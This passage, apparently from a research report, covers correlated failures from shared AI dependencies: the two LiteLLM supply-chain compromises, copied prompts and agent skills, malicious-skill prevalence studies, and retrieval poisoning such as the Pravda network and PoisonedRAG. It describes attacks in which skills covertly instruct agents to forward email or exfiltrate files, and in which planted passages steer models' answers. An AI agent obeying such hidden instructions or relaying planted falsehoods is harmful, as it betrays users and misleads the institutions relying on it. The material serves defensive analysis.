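| A range that included 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 383 | Yes |
| A range that stopped short of them | 74 | No |
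| One exact, safe version | 209 | No |

The share is higher than PyPI's because it counts packages that would have accepted a malicious version, whether or not anyone installed them that morning. Many people who did install these packages had a lock file, which lists the exact version and digital fingerprint of every package in a program, including indirect dependencies. A lock file made before the attack kept the malicious versions out, even if every package in the program would have accepted them.

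However, a package's lock file protects only its own developers. Someone who installs the package elsewhere gets the newest version of LiteLLM that the package allows. A hospital could therefore have received the malware by installing an agent framework such as CrewAI, without choosing LiteLLM. Package authors allow a range of versions because two packages that require different exact versions of LiteLLM cannot be installed together. The person assembling the final program is usually in the best position to pin every dependency to an exact version.

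Exact version numbers had slowed the repair of Log4j, but here they kept malware out.

Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs to run, were also unaffected. LiteLLM built the image with pinned dependencies and did not use the malicious packages on PyPI. Institutions that built their own images that morning with an instruction to install the latest LiteLLM did not have this protection.

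### October: LiteLLM's own pipeline publishes the malware

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process within a week of the March attack. It announced that it would run security scans in isolated environments and keep the release process in a separate repository. It also adopted Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI accepts new versions only from a designated build process with a short-lived credential, so there would no longer be a permanent PyPI token to steal. The company began signing its Docker images and made it impossible to replace an image's contents after release.

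In October an attacker took over LiteLLM's build process. FutureSearch had written that Trusted Publishing would have prevented the March attack, because the attackers would have had to take over the build process to succeed.

In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Jensen and Wang (2026), who work for LiteLLM, trace the attack to May 27, when someone accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and identified the keys to revoke, but never revoked the master key. The tool held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose changes to code. LiteLLM had given it a token belonging to the owner of its entire GitHub organisation, rather than one with only the permissions this required.

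On October 10, an attacker used the master key to get the owner's token, and then collected tokens belonging to two engineers. The attacker proposed a change that would make the release system fetch code from a malicious repository. One of the new controls required approval for the change, which the attacker could not get, so the attacker used the owner's powers to switch that control off.

Releasing a new version still normally required approval from an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, however, the company was releasing fixes more often than usual and had temporarily let any engineer approve a release that another had started. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the approval rule anyway, though this might have attracted more attention.

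On October 21, LiteLLM's pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version 1.107.0. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that the malicious code ran whenever any Python program started. It stole the keys for model companies' services from the LiteLLM proxy's database, along with other secrets on the machine. It also installed a second program that checked hourly for new code to run, so the attacker could keep using an infected machine.

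| | March 24 | October 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Credential left working after an earlier exposure | Access to Trivy's build system | Master key to LiteLLM's agent tool |
| Access used to publish | A PyPI publishing token | GitHub tokens of the owner and two engineers |
| Route to users | Direct upload to PyPI | LiteLLM's own release pipeline |
| Malicious releases | Two versions on PyPI | One version on PyPI, plus official Docker images |
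| Time available on PyPI | About 40 minutes (LiteLLM) or 2 hours 32 minutes (PyPI) | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Downloads from PyPI | 46,996 (FutureSearch) or over 119,000 (PyPI) | About 49,000 |
| Users pinned to an earlier version | Protected | Protected |

The October download count comes from the security company Wiz and is cited in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Like the March figures, it does not show how many victims there were. As of October 26, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach resulting from the release.

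Docker users were exposed this time because the attacker controlled the system that built the images. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists four image labels that led to malicious copies: "v1.107.0", "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable". LiteLLM's ban on replacing old releases could not prevent this, because 1.107.0 was a new release and a label such as "latest" is supposed to move to the newest one. Users who chose "main-stable", perhaps to be cautious, could also receive the malware. The images remained available until 14:20 UTC, about an hour longer than the PyPI package, while LiteLLM tried to wake the people who could remove them.

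Checking signatures would not have helped either, because LiteLLM's own system had signed the compromised file. Institutions that had pinned an earlier image, such as 1.106.2, were safe if they did not upgrade that day. Customers using LiteLLM's separate private release were also unaffected.

Removing a malicious package doesn't recover the keys it has stolen. In October, Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials about four and a half hours after the upload and less than three hours after PyPI had removed the package. An institution hit by either attack had to replace every key the infected machine could reach, because both attacks had started with credentials that someone knew were exposed but had not fully shut off.

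### What a three-day wait would have prevented

After the March attack, PyPI recommended waiting before installing new versions, a practice called a dependency cooldown. The Python installers pip and uv can ignore releases newer than a chosen age, and PyPI uses three days as its example. Unlike permanent pinning, a cooldown still lets an institution receive updates after a delay.

In either attack, waiting three days before installing new releases from PyPI would have protected everyone who did so. PyPI removed the malware within three hours both times, so even a one-day wait would have been enough. The wait would have helped people with unpinned installs, including those who got LiteLLM through another package, but it would have added nothing for anyone whose lock file already specified a safe version.

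A setting in pip or uv would have made no difference to Docker users in October, because neither installer controls which Docker image a server downloads. An institution would have needed a separate delay for images, for example by copying each one to its own storage and releasing it to its servers three days later.

LiteLLM could also have waited before using new versions of Trivy, a step Dholakia and Jaff included among their planned improvements. Waiting might have prevented the March attack if someone had withdrawn the malicious version before the wait ended. But a wait based on a version's age can fail when attackers redirect an old label to new code, as TeamPCP did with the Trivy tool on GitHub, because a system that trusts the label will treat the new code as an old release. Pinning to the fingerprint of the code itself avoids this problem.

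Waiting to install new versions protects much less against ordinary faults that take longer to notice. Between July 4 and July 10, 2026, two versions of LiteLLM interfered with the reuse of previously processed text when people ran Anthropic's coding tool through Amazon's cloud. The model's answers stayed correct, but LiteLLM reports that affected customers' daily spending rose two- to threefold. A customer who waited three days could still have installed a faulty version before the fix on July 10.

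### When the new version is an urgent repair

A waiting period delays fixes as well as malware. If attacks begin A hours after a fix comes out and an institution waits D hours to install it, the institution is open to attack for D − A hours, or not at all if A is larger than D.

In April 2026 LiteLLM disclosed a flaw in the part of the proxy that checks users' keys. According to the security vendor Penligent, Sysdig saw attempts to exploit it about 36 hours after the notice reached the main vulnerability databases. If LiteLLM had released the repair at the same time as the notice, an institution that waited 72 hours to install it would have been open to attack for 36 hours. The exposure was probably shorter, because Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) say in *Security Update* that LiteLLM released the repair before publishing the notice. With a head start of 36 hours or more, the institution would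 have installed the repair by the time the attempts began.

That head start may be losing its value. In *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry*, Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) argue that attackers can now give an AI model the changes in a new release and have it identify the flaw being fixed. LiteLLM therefore assumes that attackers will act on the release without waiting for the notice. This is a working assumption, not a measurement. If so, and if an attacker needs six hours to turn a fix into an attack, an institution that waits three days to install the release is exposed for 66 hours.

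One solution is to exempt urgent fixes from the waiting period. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that update dependencies automatically, do this by default for security updates. They usually need a public notice to identify a security update, so if a developer delays the notice to avoid alerting attackers, the tools won't speed up the fix. An attacker could also abuse the exemption by getting a malicious release labelled as a security update.

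LiteLLM has tried giving repairs to some users privately before publishing them. From October 6 to October 27, it offered its paying customers a repair for a critical flaw that affected only them. The flaw could let anyone who reached a customer's proxy over the network become its administrator. Jensen and colleagues report that customers had time to upgrade before attackers had the information they needed to exploit the flaw. However, LiteLLM struggled to reach every customer and confirm that they had upgraded, so it kept the flaw secret a week longer than planned. Staff also had to build, test and publish each release twice. LiteLLM opened a permanent private service in November. Such a service reduces the conflict between waiting and repairing only for those with access to it, and in October LiteLLM was still considering how to include users of the free version.

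### Who finds the malware if everyone waits

Waiting works because someone discovers the malware in the meantime. In March, those who waited would have relied on users who installed the release without waiting and sent PyPI 13 reports, the first 79 minutes after the upload.

If only a tenth as many people had installed the new version immediately, and the first report had taken ten times as long as a result, it would have come after about 13 hours, well within a three-day wait. With a hundredth as many early installers, it would have taken about five and a half days. By then everyone with a three-day wait would have been installing the malware for more than two days, so the wait would have delayed the attack but not prevented it. The real relationship is unlikely to be this simple, because people must have spent part of the 79 minutes investigating, which would take as long however many people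 installed the package. But the March malware drew attention by crashing machines, and better-written malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Security companies scan new packages as they appear, so they can find malware before it harms a customer. PyPI gives extra weight to reports from researchers it trusts, and enough of these reports trigger an automatic quarantine. This happened when TeamPCP put malware in another package, telnyx, shortly after the LiteLLM attack, although the quarantine still took 3 hours 42 minutes. In October, Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) appeared about two hours after the malicious upload. Security companies would therefore still examine new releases if everyone waited before installing them, but everyone would depend more on a small number of these companies. If their tools all missed the same disguised malware,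 every institution would wrongly take three days without a warning as a sign that the release was safe.

Institutions could reduce that dependence by installing new versions immediately on a few isolated test machines that hold only fake keys. If five of the hundred hospitals did this, the others could delay installation without relying entirely on the scanners or on someone else being compromised first. Malware that stayed inactive for the first four days would still get past the test machines unless someone read its code.

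## Shared prompts and agent skills

The malicious versions of LiteLLM did damage by running code, but a faulty or malicious sentence in a language model's instructions can change what an AI system does without any code. People now publish and copy these instructions much as they do software packages. The copies rarely come with a version history or dependency list, so nobody can trace them the way Google traced Log4j.

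### How written instructions became components

Programmers often write prompts directly into their code. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024) draws on a collection of 61,448 different prompts from 20,598 Python projects. Many are fragments because programmers tend to store parts of a prompt separately and join them when the program runs.

Other people gather finished prompts into libraries for anyone to use. *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories* (Li, Masri and colleagues, 2025) studied 92 public repositories that contained prompts but no program code. Most were general collections, with marketing the most common subject, but 20 held prompts for a particular application. One such prompt, about 1,700 words long, turns a general model into a tutor.

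A rules file gives a coding assistant standing instructions for one project, such as which programming style to use. Cursor, an AI code editor, puts these instructions at the start of the model's context, all the text the model works from when it answers. Programmers keep the file in the project's folder, so anyone who copies the project also copies its rules.

Some instructions are distributed with the model. A chat model receives one continuous text, so software has to join the system prompt, the user's questions and the model's earlier answers, with markers to show where each begins. Downloadable models usually come with a template for doing this, either inside the model file or beside it, and the template can include a default system prompt. Many institutions use the template without reading it. If it inserts a fixed date whenever a program leaves the date out, the model will have the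 wrong date at every institution that relies on the default, even though nothing is wrong with its weights.

Agent skills, the newest of these components, first appeared in October 2025 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Other companies' agents now accept the same format. Public marketplaces list thousands of skills, often by linking to their authors' GitHub folders. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2 million listings on one marketplace, SkillsMP.

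### One skill at work

Imagine that a clinic publishes this skill:

```
name: appointment-letters
description: Use when staff ask for a letter to a patient
             about an appointment.

1. Look up the appointment in the clinic calendar.
2. Write the letter in plain English, on one page.
3. Give the date in words, such as "Tuesday 4 May".
4. Save the letter as a draft. Do not send it.
```

Agents load skills in stages to save space in the context, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agent Skills in the Wild*. When a hospital's agent starts, its software puts only a skill's name and description into the context. A clerk then asks for a letter to a patient about a scan. The request fits the description, so the agent loads the skill's four numbered steps into the context, alongside the clerk's request and the hospital's system prompt. For step 1, the model produces a calendar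 search, and the software runs it and adds the result to the context. The model then writes the letter and calls the mail program to save it as a draft.

This skill contains no program and has no access of its own to the mail system. Step 4 works because the hospital has already given the agent that access. If the author changed the step to "Send the letter", the same model with the same tools would send letters that nobody had checked.

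Skills can also include scripts, which the agent runs with the user's permissions. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues collected 238,180 different skills from three marketplaces and GitHub for *Context Matters* (2026). On one marketplace, ClawHub, 44% of skills included a script, compared with 12% to 16% from the other sources. Most public skills are therefore just text, although the text often contains commands for the agent to run.

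### How much of this text is copied

Li and colleagues examined 24,800 prompts and found that 10.1% were exact copies. Most were repeats within one repository, which matter little for correlated failure. Only 661 were copies shared between repositories, and these came from 260 prompts and appeared in 15 of the 92 repositories. The researchers counted only identical text, so a prompt with one altered word did not count as a copy. Only 5 of the 67 general collections credited any authors, so someone who finds a mistake in a copied prompt often cannot tell whom to inform.

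Rules files also contain copied text. *Beyond the Prompt* (Jiang and Nam, 2025) found that 28.7% of lines in rules files from 401 projects were duplicates, some of them from shared template collections.

The most detailed evidence comes from a study of skills by Zhu and colleagues, who built a program that scores how closely two skills match in their descriptions, instructions and code, and ran it on 137,470 skills. Exact duplicates made up 14.6%, but 66.8% closely resembled at least one other skill, and 95.3% of the matching pairs had different authors. Accounts that republish other people's skills in bulk explain only part of this, since 56.1% of skills still closely resembled another when the ten most prolific accounts were excluded.

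Similarity between skills does not prove copying, because two people may write similar instructions for the same tool. Close matches also don't necessarily share the same fault. The researchers picked out 938 skills containing security-relevant code, such as a password written into the file, and found that only 16% of their close matches contained the same kind of code. As with the flawed Java packages, counting every match as faulty would greatly overstate how many have the problem.

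Institutions mostly reuse skills by copying them. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that when a marketplace removes a skill, the removal does not reach copies people have already installed.

Some skills that look like copies are reused by reference. In a report from the security company Snyk, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026, *Technical Report*) describe a skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The skill had agents check for a new version every few hours and replace their instructions with any they found. By editing one file, Moltbook's operator could have redirected agents across a user base that Snyk put at 1.5 million.

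A marketplace can create a similar dependence by sending users to GitHub for the files. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills whose owners had abandoned their GitHub addresses, which a stranger could then claim. The researchers reserved the account names themselves to prevent this. The affected skills on the marketplace Skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads, but one had 2,032.

### Mistakes that nobody planted

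Whoever writes the letter-writing skill could easily add a rule that causes trouble elsewhere. A request that patients bring a paper referral becomes outdated when referrals go electronic. A request that they fast for 12 hours before a blood test needs an exception for people who take insulin. A rule to address all letters about children to the mother leaves out fathers with sole custody. Each would seem reasonable to a busy reader but would fail the same kinds of patient at every hospital that had a copy of the skill.

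Such mistakes can persist in rules files. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues, 2026) found that 67.3% of 12,110 files in an older Cursor format had never changed after their creation. Many belonged to small practice projects that may not have needed updates. Still, 43% of projects remained active for more than 30 days after the last change to their rules.

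Jiang and Nam found rules that record recent changes, such as a note that two helper packages are no longer necessary. The note is correct for the original project but wrong for one that copies it while still using the older software. Sun and colleagues found a file that required one style of capitalisation for component names and later required another. Another file set "banana" as the default secret key for signing login tokens. Any projects that copied this rule and kept the default would share a key that anyone could look up.

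Biased wording also seems to be common. Sun and colleagues cite research by Rzig and colleagues, who found frequent bias in the collection of prompts from Python projects.

These studies measure text, and none of them tracked a faulty instruction from one institution to another to count the errors it caused. They cover public repositories, so their rates may not apply to prompts that hospitals, schools or government offices share privately. The studies of copying also did not test whether one faulty prompt produces the same error in different models.

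Whether different models make the same mistake when given the same prompt probably depends on the fault in it. An instruction to write to the mother leaves a model little to decide, so any model that follows instructions well should make the same mistake. If two instructions conflict, different models may resolve the conflict differently. A hospital that buys a second model as a safeguard but gives both models the same prompt could therefore still have every clearly worded mistake in both systems. It could check by running the same invented cases through each model, with and without the suspect sentence.

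### Why counts of malicious skills differ

Published estimates of how many skills are dangerous range from well under 1% to more than 40%, largely because researchers have counted different things.

In December 2025, Liu, Wang and colleagues collected skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and SkillsMP. After removing duplicates, very short skills and some others, they ran automated checks on the remaining 31,132. They found at least one of 14 risky patterns in 26.1%, and a pattern they rated high severity in 5.2%. The checks could not distinguish malice from carelessness, or from features that someone might misuse. For example, the checks flagged 67.4% of security-testing skills, partly because such skills legitimately contain attack tools.

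A month later, an overlapping team, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), applied a stricter test to the same two marketplaces in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In a snapshot of 98,380 skills, they found 4,287 with suspicious patterns and ran each of these in an isolated environment stocked with fake passwords. Two researchers then reviewed the 762 whose behavior called for a closer look and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the snapshot. Since both studies used the same marketplaces, most of the gap between this figure and the earlier study's 5.2% probably comes from their different definitions.

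The lower figure is a minimum because each run lasted at most 60 seconds and could miss attacks. The researchers rechecked 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and judged 1.9% of them to be missed attacks. This suggests about 80 missed attacks among all 4,130, which would raise the rate to about 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the rechecked candidates contained code that runs only under a condition the test had not met. The study does not establish how much of that code was harmful. If all of it was, the rate would be about 4%.

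One publisher accounted for 85 of the 157 confirmed skills, or 54.1%. These skills followed one template and imitated 85 brands. Without them, the rate would drop to 0.07%, so it depends heavily on how many near-copies a single attacker uploaded.

Snyk's researchers examined 3,984 skills that had appeared on ClawHub, including some since removed. Their scanner raised a critical alert for 13.4%. They manually confirmed 76 malicious skills, or 1.9%, but did not have time to review every alert. They counted a malicious skill again each time someone republished it under a new name.

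For *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected malicious skills for testing scanners. They started from public reports of malicious skills on ClawHub, searched for other uploads from the same accounts, and recovered deleted skills from old versions of the files. They found 703 malicious skills, but because they looked only for malicious ones, the collection doesn't show how common such skills are. In 86.3% of them, the instructions told the user or agent to first install a program falsely described as a prerequisite. Two accounts had uploaded 81% of the collection, so the 86.3% figure mostly reflects the habits of a few attackers.

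| Study | Skills examined | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 from two marketplaces | High-severity patterns, found automatically | 5.2% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 from the same two | Malicious behaviour, confirmed by reviewers | 0.16% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 ever on ClawHub | Critical alerts | 13.4% |
| | | Malicious skills, confirmed by hand | 1.9% |
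| Guo and colleagues | 703 known malicious skills from ClawHub | Use of a fake prerequisite | 86.3% (not a rate of malice) |

Removals also affect the results. Liu, Wang and colleagues excluded 7,353 skills whose repositories no longer existed, and they warn that malicious skills were probably overrepresented among those. Snyk's historical data and the recovered files in MalSkillBench include skills that users could no longer install from the marketplace.

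The choice of scanner can matter more than any of this. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. Together the scanners flagged 8,402 skills, but all five agreed on only 33. For 2,887 cases that two scanners had both rated as risky, the researchers used a language model to compare the skill with the rest of its project. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The true share could be higher, because a careful attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious skill.

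A count of listings is also a poor guide to the number of victims. Many listed skills have few users or none: of 62,219 skills on Skills.sh, only 755 had more than 1,000 recorded installations. One popular malicious skill could therefore do more harm than a hundred unused ones. Download counts are unreliable too, because attackers can inflate them, as Snyk's researchers warn. There have been real victims, however. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng et al., 2026) cites a report by CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, about a deceptive skill that tricked developers and AI agents into running malicious installation steps.

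### Scripts are easier to check than meaning

Liu, Chen and colleagues found 632 separate problems in the 157 malicious skills. Of these, 84.2% were in the main instruction file and 8.5% were in separate program files. The instruction file can contain commands as well as prose, so the problems found there were not necessarily all harmful sentences. Techniques that manipulate the agent through its instructions made up 33.1% of the problems. For instance, one email skill told the agent to copy every message to an outside address without mentioning it to the user. A scanner that looks for dangerous code would not detect that instruction.

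Guo and colleagues tested 12 scanner configurations on 4,000 popular, apparently harmless skills and 3,944 malicious ones. They had generated most of the malicious skills themselves to cover kinds of attack that are rare in the marketplaces. A rule-based scanner from Cisco caught 46.9% of attacks in code but 18.7% of those in written instructions. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model, caught 99.2% and 74.8% respectively. But it caught only 35.8% of the attacks that put biased or false content into the agent's answers, the category most like an honest mistake in a prompt.

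The best configuration, from the software company Sentry, caught 97.6% of attacks in written instructions but also flagged 937 of the 4,000 harmless skills. If a marketplace had 100,000 skills, 160 of them malicious, a scanner with Sentry's overall error rates would catch about 157 of the malicious skills and raise about 23,400 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 150 would be genuine.

A scanner can do better by considering what a skill is for. Ou and colleagues built a system that uses a small language model to infer which abilities a skill's stated purpose requires, and then compares what the skill does with that purpose. Internet access makes sense for a skill that installs software on servers, but not for one that formats documents. This comparison would not catch the rule about writing to mothers, because writing to a parent is part of the skill's purpose, so someone who knows the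 clinic's patients has to notice that the rule is wrong.

Reading a skill is usually quick. Zhu and colleagues found that 98% of the skills they analysed had instruction files of no more than 30 kilobytes, or roughly 5,000 words. A reviewer would expect the letter-writing skill to use the calendar and the mail program's drafts, and should question anything else, such as a program to install, instructions to fetch from the internet, or a request to hide something from the user. If the skill was adapted from a known one, comparing the two line by line shows what changed. Liu, Chen and colleagues found a copy of a presentation skill that was 98.3% identical to the original. The three added lines had the agent run a script that sent the user's files to an outside server.

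A clerk or nurse who does the work should look for honest mistakes by asking whether each rule is still current and which patients it would fail. The hospital can then disconnect the mail program and test the skill on invented patients, including a child who lives with their father and a person who takes insulin. It should keep the exact version that passed and repeat the test whenever the skill or the model changes.

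## Shared document collections and retrieval pipelines

Many institutions search the same documents with the same retrieval software, so one false passage can mislead all of them. A hospital can have someone read a skill before installing it, because most skills are short, but nobody can read every document that an AI assistant might search, especially if it searches the web.

### From document to prompt

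Suppose a housing agency builds an assistant that tells people whether they qualify for help with their rent.

The agency starts by collecting documents. It might download government web pages, buy access to a legal publisher's database, and add notes by its own staff. Other agencies can use everything except the notes. Assistants that search the live web have even more in common, since they all draw on public pages and may use the same search engine to find them.

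Software then splits the documents into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. The agency would probably use a framework, a package of ready-made retrieval code such as LangChain or LlamaIndex. The agency's programmers can choose the passage length, but it is easy to keep the one used in the framework's examples. If that length puts a rule in one passage and its exception in the next, the same split will occur at every agency with the same document and setting.

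The embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, which the software then stores in an index. Few agencies would train their own embedding model when they can download one. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) point out in *PoisonedRAG* that ChatRTX, a retrieval program from NVIDIA, uses the public model UAE-Large-V1 by default.

When a tenant asks a question, the pipeline converts it into a list of numbers too, and scores every passage against it. A common score is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. With lists of only two numbers, a question at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.98 against a passage at (0.7, 0.7) and 0 against one at (0.6, −0.8). The pipeline keeps the passages with the highest scores, often the top five, so a passage ranked below them cannot affect the answer, however accurate it is.

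Finally, the software inserts the chosen passages into the prompt, along with the tenant's question and an instruction to answer from the passages. The framework may also supply that instruction. Two agencies can therefore use the same retrieval pipeline for the whole process, even if they buy language models from different companies.

### The Pravda network

The best-known case of false documents reaching many AI systems is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes the sites as inauthentic news aggregators that rely heavily on machine translation. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed the network in February 2024. The network published an estimated 3.6 million articles that year despite having few readers, and many researchers suspect that it is meant to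 influence AI systems rather than people.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 of the Pravda network's false claims. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*) and gave no answer another 18% of the time (Shumlianskyi, 2025, *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*). NewsGuard usually tries three prompts for each claim: a neutral question, one that assumes the claim is true, and a request for help spreading it. If it did so here, about 150 of the 450 answers repeated a false claim. Seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles as sources (Daily Declaration, 2025).

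A single false story could mislead chatbots from several companies. The Decoder reports that in August 2025, six of ten chatbots repeated a fabricated claim about Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament. The six came from Mistral, Anthropic, Inflection, Microsoft, Meta and Perplexity.

NewsGuard's later audits mostly use other false claims, so they do not show whether the Pravda network is gaining or losing influence. NewsGuard (2025) found that ten chatbots repeated false claims in the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that over that year the companies had given their chatbots access to the web and made them refuse fewer questions. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of just over 28% for eleven chatbots in January 2026. In July, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content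 Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reported that eleven chatbots repeated ten pro-China claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to differences in the sources and systems that chatbots rely on in each language.

At least one chatbot was still citing the Pravda network in April 2026. Blachez (2026), in *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods*, counted 370 sites in the network, 286 of them active. When asked about a supposed typhus outbreak on a French aircraft carrier, Mistral's Le Chat confirmed it and cited a Pravda site. Le Chat repeated falsehoods about the Iran war in 15 of 30 English answers. The rate depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, with falsehoods in 1 of 10 answers to neutral questions, 6 of 10 to questions that assumed the claim was true, and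 8 of 10 to requests to spread it. The French armed forces also use Mistral's software, but their version has no internet access and so could not have fetched the article.

### How common the problem is

Other researchers have found much lower rates. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, gave four chatbots 13 prompts, repeating each prompt from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

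Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. Their own study is small, since the 416 answers come from only 13 prompts.

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, used broader questions about the war in Ukraine. Of 300 answers from four chatbots in five languages, 18% cited sources that the study attributed to the Russian state, but only two links led to the Pravda network. The share of answers citing Russian state-attributed sources also varied with the wording of the question, from 11% for neutral questions to 18% for slanted ones and 24% for those that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view.

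These results can be reconciled because NewsGuard picks claims that it already knows to be false and in circulation. Its rates therefore measure how chatbots handle such claims, not how often ordinary users come across them. Someone who asks a neutral question about a well-covered subject probably runs little risk from the Pravda network.

The risk is higher where reliable sources are missing, which is called a data void. Lawfare gives the example of Jepp Hansen, a fictional Danish pilot whom Russian state media reported killed in Ukraine. Until someone debunked the story, a search for his name would have found little except the false reports. Alyukov and colleagues found that nearly all the references to Pravda sites came in answers to similarly narrow prompts. They conclude that the chatbots cited these sites because better sources were missing, and find little evidence that the network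 had corrupted the models through their training data.

A data void is as much a concern for correlated failure as deliberate manipulation, because the same sources are missing for every chatbot that searches the web. Alyukov and colleagues found that several chatbots supported false claims in response to the same prompts, and argue that the chatbots would be unlikely to invent the same falsehood independently.

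The explanation does affect the remedy. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing the Pravda network's sites from the model's training data, but this would not stop a chatbot from finding the sites in a live search. Blocking the sites in search helps only until the same material turns up elsewhere. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025, then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network. DFRLab found that Wikipedia contributors had cited Pravda sites, so the network's claims could also reach a chatbot through a source most institutions trust. To fill a data void, someone must publish an accurate page, which can then help every chatbot that finds it.

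### One planted page

The audits test claims that have already spread to many sites, so they cannot measure how easily a new falsehood gets into chatbots' answers. To test this, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues made up 56 harmless falsehoods, such as a reason why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all red, and published a single web page about each (*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, 2026). After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every topic in neutral, excited and sceptical tones.

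Of the 504 answers, 156 (31%) included material from the planted page or a link to it. Success depended heavily on where the page was:

| Where the researchers put the page | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site more than six years old, which Google indexed automatically | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| New site, submitted to Google by hand | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| New site, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

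Within each row, all three systems answered questions about the same topics. The systems did not differ detectably on average, so users could not have protected themselves by choosing one over another. But Gemini picked up far more pages from the old site than ChatGPT did, and far fewer from the new sites. This suggests that the systems find pages in different ways, and that a planted page will often mislead one system but not another.

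Their failures still clustered by topic. After accounting for the factors they had varied, the researchers attribute nearly 37% of the remaining variation to differences between topics, so a page that worked once was more likely to work again with a different tone or system.

Only 40 of the 149 answers that drew on a planted page (27%) expressed any doubt about it. A sceptical tone made such warnings more common but did not reliably keep the page out of the answer. The experiment favoured the attacker because every question mentioned the planted topic and there was almost no competing information. But it used only one page per topic, and several pages that appeared to confirm one another might have been more effective.

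### Planting text in a closed collection

An institution that searches only its own collection avoids the open web, but a false text that gets into the collection is much more likely to change the model's answer. Zou and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 with an attack they call PoisonedRAG. They chose 100 questions and a wrong answer to each, then added five false texts per question to a collection of 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia. The language model gave the attackers' answer to 97% of the questions.

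The researchers began each false text with a copy of the question so that the text would closely resemble it. They then added about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that stated the wrong answer as fact. For the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", the text might report that Tim Cook had left Apple to take the job.

The millions of genuine passages gave almost no protection because the model received only the top five passages, and on average 96% of those were planted.

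The attack also worked across different systems. The success rate was 97%, 96% and 95% with three embedding models, although two of these were closely related. With eight language models, it ranged from 88% to 97%. Knowing the embedding model helped the attackers place slightly more of their texts in the top five, but their success rate stayed at 97%. An attacker could therefore mislead several institutions with one set of texts, even if those institutions used different embedding and language models.

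Zou and colleagues also tried the false statements without the copied question. This is closer to an honest mistake, which isn't written to rank well in searches, although an honest mistake would be less likely to appear five times. The success rate fell to 69% on the Wikipedia collection and 57% on a collection of web pages, but was 100% on a third collection. Ordinary false text can evidently cause many wrong answers when it happens to match the question.

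Later attacks used fewer texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents CorruptRAG, an attack that uses only one false text per question and outperformed existing attacks on several datasets. Guerra and colleagues needed only one page on the live web. A network can influence an answer with one article, rather than millions, if that article ranks high enough.

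Defences have had mixed success at best. Zou and colleagues tested paraphrasing and a filter for text to which a language model assigns low probability, and judged both insufficient. The filter can do little against false text that another language model wrote in fluent English. *RevPRAG* (2024) instead looks for signs of poisoning in the language model's internal activity while it answers.

Controlling what enters the collection may be more reliable than trying to recognise false text later. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) recommends lists of approved sources, labels showing where each passage came from, and checks for outdated documents. Approved lists should keep out most planted pages, but they also make institutions more dependent on the sources that everyone approves, and an error by a respected publisher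 will still get through.

### Ten agencies and one wrong rule

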